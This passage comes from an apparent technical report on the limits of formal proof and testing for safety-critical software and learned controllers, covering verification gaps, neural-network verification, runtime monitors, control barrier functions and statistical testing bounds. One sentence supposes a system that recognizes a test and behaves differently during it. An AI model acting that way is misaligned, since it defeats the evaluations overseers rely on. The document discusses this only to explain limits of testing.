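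Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols themselves, which the proofs covered, and found none. They found 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without such proofs. They attribute the difference to redundancy. A proved component can violate its intended behavior only if a programmer makes a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it.

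Those 12 bugs were only about 2 percent of the 555 sampled, however. Storage and management tools accounted for 390. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing bug counts between small prototypes and large products, and a protocol bug may do more damage than most. But proving only the protocol in such a product would probably leave most of its bugs in place.

### A secure handshake with an insecure use

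In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on a Wi-Fi protocol that researchers had proved secure more than ten years earlier. When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on an encryption key. After the third message, the phone installs the key and sets a packet counter to its starting value. The encryption is safe only if the phone never uses the same key with the same counter value twice.

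If the router gets no reply to its third message, it sends the message again. Many devices responded to the repeated message by reinstalling the same key and resetting the counter. An attacker could cause this by blocking the reply, and could then decrypt some of the traffic. The earlier proof had established that the key stays secret and that each side is talking to the right partner, and both remained true during the attack. The proof did not require that a device install a key only once, and its model did not describe installation.

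### Where the failures occurred

The table sorts these failures by whether the specification, the environment model or the trusted base was at fault, though some could fit more than one category. For example, Fonseca and colleagues classify Chapar's packet bugs as faulty connecting code, but the table lists them under the environment model because the proof assumed a network that the servers didn't have.

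| Verified system | What went wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Six bugs in the unverified front end | Trusted base |
| CompCert | Two bugs from a missing size limit in the processor model | Environment model |
| seL4 | Timing leaks in the processor | Environment model |
| Verdi | Seven bugs in code for the network, disk and recovery | Trusted base |
| Verdi | Proved code ran out of memory that the proof had treated as unlimited | Environment model |
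| Chapar | Two bugs from lost or duplicated packets | Environment model |
| Chapar | Leftover data in a library's buffer corrupted later messages | Trusted base |
| Chapar | A check that could never fail | Specification |
| IronFleet | No requirement to ignore duplicate requests | Specification |
| IronFleet | Three bugs in the verification tools | Trusted base |
| Wi-Fi handshake | No requirement to install a key only once | Specification |

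Trusted-base bugs are the most numerous and generally the easiest to find and fix. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests aimed mainly at the connections between proved and unproved code, which caught 13 of the 16 bugs they reported. Gaps in a specification are harder to test for, because the tester needs an idea of what is missing. The Wi-Fi gap lasted over a decade in a protocol that many specialists had studied.

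The cases in this section don't give us a failure rate, because companies publicize their successes, researchers publish the failures they find interesting, and engineers choose to prove systems that are small and stable enough for proof to be practical. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody collects evidence of how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, notes that a proved program could in principle be assigned a dangerous failure rate of zero. He adds that few such programs exist and that even these can fail because of wrong requirements or faulty proof tools.

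A clean record is also weaker evidence for proof if unproved software does nearly as well. Hoare's 1996 paper cites an analysis that attributed only about ten of several thousand deaths linked to dependence on computers to software errors. That count is old and disputed, but if it is roughly right, a quarter of a century without a software accident on one metro line would not be remarkable. Comparisons of proof and testing on the same or similar software are stronger evidence, and they favor proof for the parts it covers.

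### The price of a proof

Around 2012 Regehr still found it "almost unbelievably difficult" to produce proofs about real software. The seL4 proof took about ten times as much work as the kernel itself, which supports his view. The railway industry reports much better figures. *B in Large-Scale Projects*, a short paper from Siemens, which took over Matra's business, claims that B is cheaper than conventional methods over a whole project, from specification to validation. Bonvoisin says that proving finished software costs RATP about as much as ordinary validation the first time and less whenever the software changes. Bonvoisin also says that replacing validation tests with proof cuts the validation workload by roughly 25 percent. Both organizations had years of practice on one kind of product, experience that a newcomer would lack.

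Language models may reduce the cost of formal verification more widely, because a program can check the proofs they write. If a proof contains a false step, the checker rejects it and the model can try again, so the model's mistakes mostly waste computing time.

In September 2025 a group that included Max Tegmark published *A benchmark for vericoding*, which measures how often models can write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. Ordinary commercial models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, the language used for IronFleet, where an automatic prover fills in many of the proof steps. They succeeded on 44 percent in Verus, a similar tool for Rust, and 27 percent in Lean, where the model has to write more of the steps itself. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year, so the 2025 figures probably understate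 what current models can do. But the tasks are mostly small, and a high score doesn't show that a model could have produced the proof of seL4.

These tasks also supply the specification. *Verina*, another benchmark from 2025, requires models to write the specification too, for short programs in Lean. The best general-purpose model produced a sound and complete specification about half the time, but its proofs succeeded in fewer than one attempt in twenty. Proof was still the bigger bottleneck, at least in Lean. As proofs become easier to produce, specification should become the bigger one. For RATP, this had largely happened by 2016, when the software was nearly under control but the requirements for the whole railway were not.

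Making proofs easier to produce also makes a weak specification more dangerous. IronFleet's programmers made the system ignore duplicate requests because they knew users would expect it, although the specification did not require it. Nothing would lead a model that searches for any program that passes verification to include this feature, and the seven-line change shows that a program without it would still pass. Having the same model write the specification too would remove the independence between program and specification that De Millo and colleagues thought essential.

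## Guarantees for systems with learned components

RATP's engineers could write down what a train controller must do, then prove that its code did it. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds thousands or millions of numbers set by training, and an engineer can learn almost nothing about how the network will behave by reading it. For jobs like recognizing pedestrians, nobody can write the specification either. Researchers still have four main ways to prove something about a system that uses such a network. They can analyze the network itself, surround it with a simpler program that overrules it when necessary, filter its commands through a mathematical condition on how the machine moves, or measure its errors and prove that the rest of the machine tolerates errors of that size.

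### Analyzing the network

Many of the networks that people have verified consist of units called ReLUs, short for rectified linear units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Take a toy network with one input and two of these units:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Suppose $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1, and we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method carries ranges through the network layer by layer, as abstract interpretation does for ordinary code. Each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. One of the two units always outputs 0, so they can never both output 1, but tracking each unit's range separately loses that information.

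One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If $x$ is zero or more, the second unit outputs zero and $y = x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, the first unit outputs zero and $y = -x$, which is also at most 1. The network is linear within each case, so the check is easy. But a network with $n$ units can have $2^n$ cases, which is a 91-digit number for 300 units.

Another remedy is to carry formulas through the network in place of ranges. When $z$ lies between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is never more than $(z+1)/2$. Therefore

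$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1,$$

and we have proved the property without splitting anything. On larger networks these bounds are usually too loose at first. Leading tools compute them, split a unit where they are too loose, compute them again for each case, and continue until they have a proof, a counterexample or no time left.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used case splitting to verify neural networks built for ACAS Xu. This is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's next-generation system for preventing midair collisions. The designers of ACAS Xu computed the best turn for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 small networks, trained to imitate the table, needs less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300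 ReLUs. It takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as inputs, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

The Reluplex program searches for an input that violates a property. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities, and splits a unit of the network into its two cases only after several attempts to avoid the split. If the search rules out every possibility, the property holds for all inputs in the stated range, including those between simulated encounters.

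Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead, and it held on all 42 networks they checked. Another, about a distant and much slower aircraft, held on 41 networks, while the check timed out on four, after about 110 hours of computing in total. A third property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but people later judged the behavior acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so the error was in the specification. The check of another property found an input on which a network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

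The ten properties concern only the advice. They don't rule out a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft then move. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with an analysis of that motion. They also warn that Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, so its results are not strictly guaranteed.

### Proofs about the aircraft's motion

In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues used a theorem prover to study the advice to climb or descend that ACAS X gives human pilots. They modeled the motion of the aircraft, not the internal workings of the advisory system. In the model, two aircraft fly straight courses as seen from above. The pilot may take up to five seconds to respond to a first advisory, then accelerates up or down at no less than a stated rate. For a given sequence of advisories, the theorems establish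 whether the aircraft will be at least 100 feet apart vertically when their paths cross, whatever the pilot does within those limits.

This kind of proof applies to a table, a neural network or any other source of advice, because it concerns only what happens once the pilot has the advice. An earlier analysis of this kind found situations in which ACAS X gave advice that would not prevent a collision even if the pilot followed it, although safe advice was available. Verifying that a network matched the table would not have revealed this. Proofs about motion do not establish which advisory a network will give, so a full argument also needs verification of the network and evidence that pilots respond in time.

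### How large a network can be

Annual competitions give some idea of how far network verification has come since Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on one with 13 tools and 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting on graphics processors.

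The size of a neural network is a poor guide to how much anyone can prove about it. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers set during training, while the largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million. But some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to vary. The competition also included vision transformers, a more recent design for processing images. These are so hard to verify that their proposers had to cut them down to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. The transformer problems let each color value in an image change by at most 1/255, which is one step of brightness.

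Rounding also causes problems, because many tools reason about exact real numbers while the computer that runs the network rounds them. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of breaking the property, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges would have to mark both correct. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026, though they say borderline cases can still be decided either way.

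### Why local robustness is not safety

Many of these problems involve only local robustness, which is stability under small changes to a given input. Katz and colleagues checked this at five points for one ACAS Xu network. Around one point, they proved that changes of up to 0.025 in the scaled inputs could not alter the advisory, but changes of 0.05 could. A proof for a larger range around another point took about four hours. These results cover only small regions around the five points, and the network's inputs in flight will almost always fall outside them.

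A robust answer can still be wrong, and the small vision transformers in the competition misclassify about 40 percent of ordinary test images. A low sun or a wet lens also changes an image by far more than one step of brightness.

Researchers need meaningful inputs to state properties that are closer to safety. One benchmark in the competition provides them for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A second network, placed in front of the first, is trained to generate an image from the aircraft's distance from the center line, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has these four inputs instead of an image's many pixels, so people can state and check a rule about how the aircraft should steer from each position. The proof then covers every image that the second network can generate. Whether a camera on a real taxiway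 will produce similar images is an empirical question, as it was with EASA's wind models.

### Overruling the network

If the network is too complicated to verify, engineers can add a simpler *runtime monitor*, which checks the machine while it operates and intervenes when a safety condition is about to fail. In the *Simplex architecture*, a common form of runtime monitoring, a complex controller runs alongside a simple, carefully built one. Engineers work out the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe, and the monitor gives it control when the machine reaches the edge of that set. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight controller is highly optimized, and a backup based on the older 747's control laws keeps the plane within the 747's limits.

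In the 2010s the US Air Force equipped F-16 fighters with an override called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. When that path comes too close to the ground on a stored terrain map, the system flies the maneuver itself and then returns control to the pilot. Auto GCAS has saved several pilots, including some who had passed out during tight turns. It would work just as well with a neural network in place of the pilot, because the override does not depend on why the aircraft is diving. It relies on the aircraft's measured position and speed and on the map, so it will not avoid a new tower that the map lacks.

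Kouskoulas and colleagues turned their theorems into an override for ACAS X. Once a second, the override checks whether a proven-safe sequence of advisories would still be available if it waited until the next check, and it intervenes only if none would be. They tested it in simulation on 12,109 encounters chosen because following ACAS X's advice could lead to a collision. When the sensors met the proofs' assumptions, the override prevented every near-collision.

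Then they used the noisy position estimates from ACAS X's tracking software, which developers improved in later versions. In one encounter the true horizontal distance fell from 600 feet to 500 within seconds, while the estimate rose from 50 feet to 800. With noise like this, ACAS X alone had a near-collision in about 90 percent of the dangerous encounters, and ACAS X with the override in about 45 percent. The override roughly halved the rate but left it far from zero, and the only change from the earlier test was the position data the override received. In a broader sample of 500,000 typical encounters, the override reduced near-collisions only from 1.69 to 1.63 per 10,000, because the situations it was designed for are rare.

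A system that overrides a learned component also needs a safe fallback. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson et al., 2023) notes that a monitor that only disconnects a faulty component suits functions the aircraft can do without. Landing guidance can often be one of these, since the pilot can go around. If the aircraft cannot do without the function, it needs a backup and a reliable way to detect when the learned component has gone wrong. Checking that outputs fall within a plausible range may be enough for simple components, but a neural network's wrong outputs can also fall within that range.

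### Shields

A *shield* removes dangerous actions from the options before a learned controller chooses. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, describe a shield for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn a reward. Their example starts with a proof about a car approaching an obstacle. The car may accelerate only if it could still stop in time after speeding up for a full reaction period, even under the worst disturbance the model allows. A program converts the proved model into arithmetic checks that the car can perform as it drives, and produces a proof that the checks are right. The learner can choose any action that passes. If the model's equations are accurate, the car never reaches an unsafe state, even during training.

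The equations might not be accurate, so the car also compares its actual motion in each cycle with the motion they predict. On unexpected ice the two differ, but only after the car has started to slide. The proof then no longer shows which actions are safe, so the algorithm lets the learner choose any action. A refined version rewards the learner for returning to conditions in which the equations hold. In experiments the learner returned quickly, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

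### What the monitor must perceive

These overrides all require data on the machine's position and surroundings. For Auto GCAS this is fairly easy to provide, because terrain is fixed. A car has to detect other cars, cyclists and dogs, and it usually does so with the kind of neural network that the monitor is meant to constrain. If the monitor relies on the same network, it will also fail to detect any pedestrian the network misses.

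Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a car cannot be simple enough to verify, tolerant enough not to brake hard on an empty highway, and sensitive enough to prevent collisions in most ordinary conditions, all at once. Their example is a monitor that relies on LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, in falling snow. If the monitor brakes only when a tenth of the pulses bounce back from something close, it could miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer than that. If the threshold is much lower, the car may brake for snowflakes. Software that distinguishes snow from motorcycles would solve the problem, but would probably be too complicated to verify.

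Their proposal, *certified control*, requires the main system to give the monitor evidence that its proposed action is safe. Each LiDAR reading is physical evidence of a clear line from the sensor to the point where the pulse bounced back. The main system can use any software, including neural networks, to select readings from pulses that passed between the snowflakes and together cover the width and height of the path ahead. It sends these readings to the monitor with its proposed action. The sensor signs each reading cryptographically, so the main system cannot invent any. The monitor checks only that the signatures are valid, the readings are closely spaced, and the distances are long enough. If the network selects badly, the car may brake unnecessarily, but the network cannot hide a truck, because no pulse passes through one.

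That seems a worthwhile tradeoff where it applies. Jackson and colleagues tried it on a race car and formally verified the LiDAR check. The sensors and brakes remain in the trusted base, and the evidence rules out only objects above a certain size. It also covers only the current state of the path, so it is poor evidence of whether a child on the sidewalk is about to run into the lane.

A monitor is itself a program, and the tools used to build it can have bugs. NASA engineers write monitors for experimental aircraft in a language called Copilot, which a compiler translates into C. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the C code behaves like the original. They built it in just under a year. Testing it on Copilot's own examples exposed several compiler faults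 that could make a correct monitor behave incorrectly once translated. One fault made a function return 1 for an input of 0, when it should have returned 0. Copilot's developers have since fixed these faults.

### When the right answer is already in a table

To build a *safety net*, engineers compare a network with a table of correct answers and store every entry the network gets wrong in a smaller table. In use, the computer looks in the smaller table first and consults the network only if the situation is not there. This avoids the need for a separate judgment about danger.

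Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tested this on simplified open-source systems modeled on ACAS X. The network and its list of exceptions together reproduce every entry in the full table exactly. In the best designs, the network alone matched at least 97 percent of the table, and the combination took up almost a thousand times less space than the table for horizontal advice and more than ten times less for vertical advice.

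This is a rare complete guarantee for a system that contains a neural network. It depends on the table being a complete specification, and nobody has such a table for pedestrians. The guarantee also covers only the points on the table's grid, but real aircraft fly between them. An earlier version verified whole regions between grid points, but only for a much reduced problem. A perfect copy of a table also reproduces any bad advice in it, such as the advice Kouskoulas and colleagues were trying to correct.

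### Control barrier functions

Engineers can also build the safety condition into the equations of motion. Let $x$ be the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and $u$ the command to its motors or brakes, chosen from the set $U$ of commands that they can carry out. The state changes according to

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u,$$

where $f$ is how the machine moves if left alone and $g$ is the effect of the command. Next, choose a function $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. It is a *control barrier function* if, for every state with $h(x) \ge 0$,

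$$\max_{u \in U}\ \nabla h(x)\cdot\bigl(f(x) + g(x)u\bigr) \ \ge\ -\gamma\, h(x).$$

The left side is the highest rate of change of $h$, possibly negative, that any available command can produce. The inequality means that some command can always keep the safety margin $h$ from shrinking faster than $\gamma$ times its current value. The permitted rate of loss therefore approaches zero as the margin does. If the machine always uses such a command, then $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, so a margin that starts positive stays positive.

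Consider a slow robot whose speed we can set directly. Let $h$ be its distance from a wall, and let $\gamma$ be 1 per second. The robot may approach at up to 2 meters per second when it is 2 meters away and at up to half a meter per second when it is half a meter away, so it never reaches the wall. A learned controller can propose any speed, and a filter replaces it with the nearest speed that satisfies the inequality.

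This doesn't work for a car with the same $h$. The distance to the wall shrinks at whatever speed the car already has, and no command can change that speed instantly. An $h$ based on stopping distance works because stopping distance depends on both the car's speed and its brakes.

Kim argues that published work often neglects this distinction. He calls a function that only describes the safe region a *candidate*, and calls it a barrier function only after someone has checked that the inequality can be satisfied in every state in the claimed region, given the real limits on the motors. Work that skips this check ends up with theorems that assume a safe controller exists. There may be states in which no available command satisfies the inequality, so the filter has no command to choose.

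Kim uses the term *passively safe* for machines that stay safe when they receive no commands, such as a robot that can stop instantly among fixed obstacles. He compared such robots with ones that have momentum by simulating 100 trials in each setting, with ten round obstacles in a square 10 meters wide. The robot without momentum never hit anything, even with a crude rule that forbade it only from being inside an obstacle at the next step. With momentum, a similar rule led to collisions in 87 to 93 percent of trials. The barrier method led to no collisions at any speed limit he tried when it was tuned cautiously, but to collisions in as many as 82 percent of trials when it was tuned aggressively. Kim points out that a lack of collisions in these trials does not prove a setting safe.

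Kim also trained robots to move through a crowd of moving obstacles. With 20 obstacles, the ordinary learned controller collided in 19.4 percent of 500 runs. Adding a reward for satisfying the barrier inequality during training reduced collisions to 15.6 percent. Filtering the ordinary controller's commands instead reduced them to 10.8 percent, and doing both reduced them to 9.8 percent. A robot that collides in about one run out of ten is not safe, even though a paper could truthfully describe it as using a control barrier function. Avoiding one obstacle can require a command that brings the robot closer to another. The theorem assumes continuous control, but the computer issues commands ten times a second.

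Kim's claim that these mistakes are common is an expert judgment, since he does not count the papers that make them. He does not reject the method. Engineers can compute a valid safe set for machines with few variables, using the sort of backward calculation used for the DC9-30, but for larger machines they often have only candidate sets that have not been shown to be valid.

### Statistical guarantees

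These filters and overrides all need an accurate estimate of the machine's state, but learned perception makes mistakes. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove a large perception network correct, because there is no specification, modern networks are too large for the available methods, and failures are so easy to find that a perfect network seems unlikely. They propose proving bounds on how often the network errs, with each input weighted by how often it will occur in use.

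*Conformal prediction* is a simple way to obtain such a bound. Suppose a camera system estimates how far an aircraft is from the runway's center line. Engineers record $n$ approaches, measure the true position by other means, and note the largest error in each approach. They sort these errors from smallest to largest. To get a bound that fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, they take the error in place $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call that error $q$. Then the largest error $s_{\text{new}}$ on the next approach satisfies

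$$P(s_{\text{new}} \le q) \ \ge\ 1 - \epsilon.$$

With 99 approaches and $\epsilon = 0.1$, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 2 meters, the error on the next approach has at least a 90 percent chance of staying within 2 meters.

If the next approach comes from the same conditions as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument requires no knowledge of the network, so it applies however large or hard to interpret the network is.

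It does require the new approach to be like the old ones. The technical condition is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the approaches, new one included, would not change their probabilities. Suppose that 80 percent of approaches during testing were in clear air and 20 percent in haze. In clear air the error always stayed within 2 meters, but in haze it did so only half the time. Overall, the bound held on

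$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

of approaches, as promised. Now the airline starts flying to a coastal airport where 60 percent of approaches are hazy. The bound holds on only

$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

of them. The failure rate has tripled, although neither the network nor the aircraft has changed. The theorem is still true, but its premise is not. Engineers could restore the 90 percent figure by collecting new data at the new airport, if they notice that they need to.

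The guarantee in this example was also weaker than it looked, even under the original conditions. The 90 percent was an average over all approaches, most of which were easy. On approaches in haze, the bound had only a 50 percent chance of holding.

Bounding a small failure probability also takes a lot of data. The formula gives a finite bound only if $n + 1$ is at least $1/\epsilon$, so a bound for a one-in-a-million failure rate, like the one EASA sets for touchdown limits, would require at least 999,999 recorded approaches.

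### Perception contracts

An error bound alone does not establish that the aircraft will land safely. In their landing study, Li and colleagues link the two with a *perception contract*, a stated limit on the network's error that the controller provably tolerates.

Suppose engineers prove that the aircraft stays on the runway whenever the camera's error remains below 2 meters throughout the approach. Together with the conformal bound, this proof implies that the aircraft leaves the runway on at most 10 percent of landings. The true rate may be much lower, because most errors beyond 2 meters might do no harm, but the argument doesn't establish that. No airline would accept a 10 percent risk, and a controller proven to tolerate errors of 5 meters might lower the bound more than a better network would, because errors that large may be much rarer.

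Quanta Magazine reported in early 2024 that Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois had used this approach for keeping cars in their lanes and for landing aircraft. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing it for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental airplane after simulations showed better alignment with the runway. Boeing's Dragos Margineantu said the hard part would be finding out what the engineers did not know, since most errors come from things people think they know.

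He described landing as two tasks, lining up with the runway and checking that it is clear. An error range suits the first task because position is a number, and an estimate of it can be off by a little or a lot. It suits the second task less well. If the network fails to detect a truck on the runway, there is no distance estimate to correct, and a controller that tolerates a 5-meter position error will still land on the truck.

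## How much safety testing can demonstrate

Testing a whole machine runs into much the same arithmetic as conformal prediction, because rare failures seldom show up in small samples.

Suppose a flight computer fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. Its chance of running for $t$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To rule out a failure rate of $\lambda$ or worse, we need a test so long that a computer this bad would have only a small chance, $\alpha$, of passing it. Setting $e^{-\lambda t} = \alpha$ gives

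$$t = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{\lambda}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 5 percent, $-\ln\alpha$ is about 3, so the test must last about three times the average interval between failures that we want to rule out.

| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands |
| Less than 1 failure in 1 million landings | 3 million landings |
| Less than 1 failure in 10 million hours | 30 million hours (3,400 years on one unit) |
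| Less than 1 failure in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours (340,000 years on one unit) |

The 95 percent means that a computer that just misses the target would pass the test only one time in twenty. It isn't the probability that the computer meets the target.

The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliner equipment is one in a billion per flight hour, which is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this rate still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

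Testing many copies at once would save time, but Butler and Finelli note in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. If each computer fails on average once in ten billion hours, testing ten at once would take an average of about 114,000 years to produce one failure.

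### When the formula applies

The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that each situation occurs as often in testing as it will in service. The design must not change during the test, so if engineers fix a bug, they have to start counting again. Testers also have to notice every failure. The same formula applies to driverless cars, with miles in place of hours, but it does not work for a system that can recognize a test and behave differently during it.

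Software failures can be treated as random, with a constant rate, because nobody knows when an input that causes a failure will arrive. The program itself doesn't wear out, and it will fail every time it gets that input.

In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue that this model rarely fits real programs, which store information between runs. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. After 65,535 correct runs, the counter wraps around to zero and the next run fails. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replies that their examples don't satisfy the model's conditions. That is a fair defense of the mathematics, but a tester who sees only inputs and outputs can't know that the program contains such a counter.

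The other main example is a program that mishandles February 29. If it started on March 1, 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail the next day. This is less damaging to the formula than it looks, because that record supports only a claim of less than one failure in about 11,700 hours, which is true of the program in the long run. The formula misleads when 1,000 copies run over the same four years. It then counts 35 million hours and supports a claim of less than one failure in 11.7 million hours, but the next day all 1,000 copies fail together. Hours on different copies can be added together only if the copies would fail at different times.

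None of this makes it easier to certify an aircraft by testing alone. When the formula's assumptions do not hold, a test with no failures usually supports a weaker claim than the formula gives.

### What to believe after a clean test

Engineers and passengers want to know how likely the system is to keep working, and Bayesian statistics gives an answer if we first say how likely each failure rate seemed before the test. Suppose we treat every value of $\lambda$ as equally likely. After $t$ hours without a failure, low rates have gained weight and the probability density is $t e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging over it, the chance of surviving a further $s$ hours is

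$$\int_0^\infty t e^{-\lambda t}\, e^{-\lambda s}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}.$$

If $s$ equals $t$, this probability is one half, which is why Rushby gives an even chance of another 100,000 hours without failure. After a 100,000-hour test, the probability of a billion hours without failure is about 1 in 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, since nobody thinks a failure rate of 1,000 per hour is as likely as one close to zero. So they also ask how confident an engineer would have to be before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their examples, the engineer must already give it a 46 percent chance, so the test adds only four percentage points.

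### Where testing alone is enough

Testing works much better when the required reliability is modest. A reactor's emergency shutdown system might have to act twice a year, or 60 times in 30 years. Bertolino and Strigini (1998) calculate in *Assessing the risk due to software faults* that a system that fails on one demand in 1,000 has a 94 percent chance of handling all 60 correctly. Testers can support a claim that the failure rate is that low with a few thousand simulated emergencies.

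*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes the case of Britain's Sizewell B reactor. The plan required the reactor's main protection software to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but in the early 1990s experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. The plant also had a simpler hardware backup, and a review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough for the software. Regulators licensed the reactor based on the quality of the development process and extensive analysis of the code. Realistic testing later supported the one-in-1,000 figure with high confidence. The plant's designers and regulators therefore made the claim testable partly by relying less on the software.

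Clinical trials are the best-known case of establishing safety mainly by observation. Regulators can approve a drug without knowing exactly how it works, but the safety targets are far weaker than in aviation. Large trials before approval often involve a few thousand patients. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the formula supports a claim that it affects fewer than one in 1,000. A drug that kills one patient in 10,000 would have about a 74 percent chance of killing nobody in such a trial, and would then kill about 100 of its first million users. That risk may be acceptable for a serious disease, and doctors keep reporting side effects after approval. At the same rate per landing, an airline with 1,000 landings a day would have a fatal accident about every ten days.

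### Fixing bugs as they appear

Engineers might shorten the test by learning from the program's failures. They run the program until it fails, fix the bug, run it again, and use the lengthening intervals between failures to estimate how reliable the latest version is. Statisticians call this *reliability growth modeling*. Littlewood and Strigini say it often gives accurate predictions for modest reliability targets.

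Butler and Finelli tried to extend the method to aviation's targets, using data from an earlier experiment with six programs. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after engineers removed its first bug, and on fewer than one in 1,000 after they removed the sixth. The failure rates fell roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. To have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a program that handles ten inputs a second can fail on no more than about three inputs in a quadrillion ($10^{15}$).

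If the trend continued, engineers would reach this target after removing 23 bugs. But the 23rd would appear only about once in 100 trillion inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take from about 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the trend holds at failure rates where nobody can check it.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testing tends to find the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also add a new fault, and the only way to test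 for that is another long run without failures.

### Simulation

Cheap computers have removed part of the problem. If 10,000 processors each simulated flight at 100 times real speed, they would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible, but said other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results can be trusted.

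But a simulator, like any environment model, can leave something out. Suppose it omits a kind of gust that brings down an aircraft once in ten million hours. No amount of flying in that simulator will reveal the gust, so the simulated fleet can fly for 3 billion hours without an accident while the real accident rate is 100 times the target.

Real flights provide only a rough check on the simulator. A manufacturer that flies 100 landings, as EASA's rules typically require, can compare touchdown positions with the simulated ones in detail and learn much more than by counting misses. Still, a discrepancy that affects one landing in 1,000 has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in any of them. Simulation is very good at exposing faults in combinations of conditions that a test pilot might not meet for years. A simulation that finds no faults is weaker evidence, because it supports a one-in-a-billion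 claim only if the chance that the simulator has missed something important is also tiny.

### Separate programs, shared mistakes

Engineers protect against hardware failure by installing spares, since well-separated circuits seldom break at the same moment, but extra copies of a program all have the same bugs. To avoid shared bugs, *N-version programming* has separate teams write different programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output.

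If the programs fail independently, the system is far more reliable than any one of them. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three programs run once a second, and each fails on one run in a million. Two would fail together on about three runs in a trillion, so the system would fail roughly once in 90 million hours. Testers could check each program's failure rate in little more than a month. But if the programs don't fail independently, the system might fail as often as once in 90 hours.

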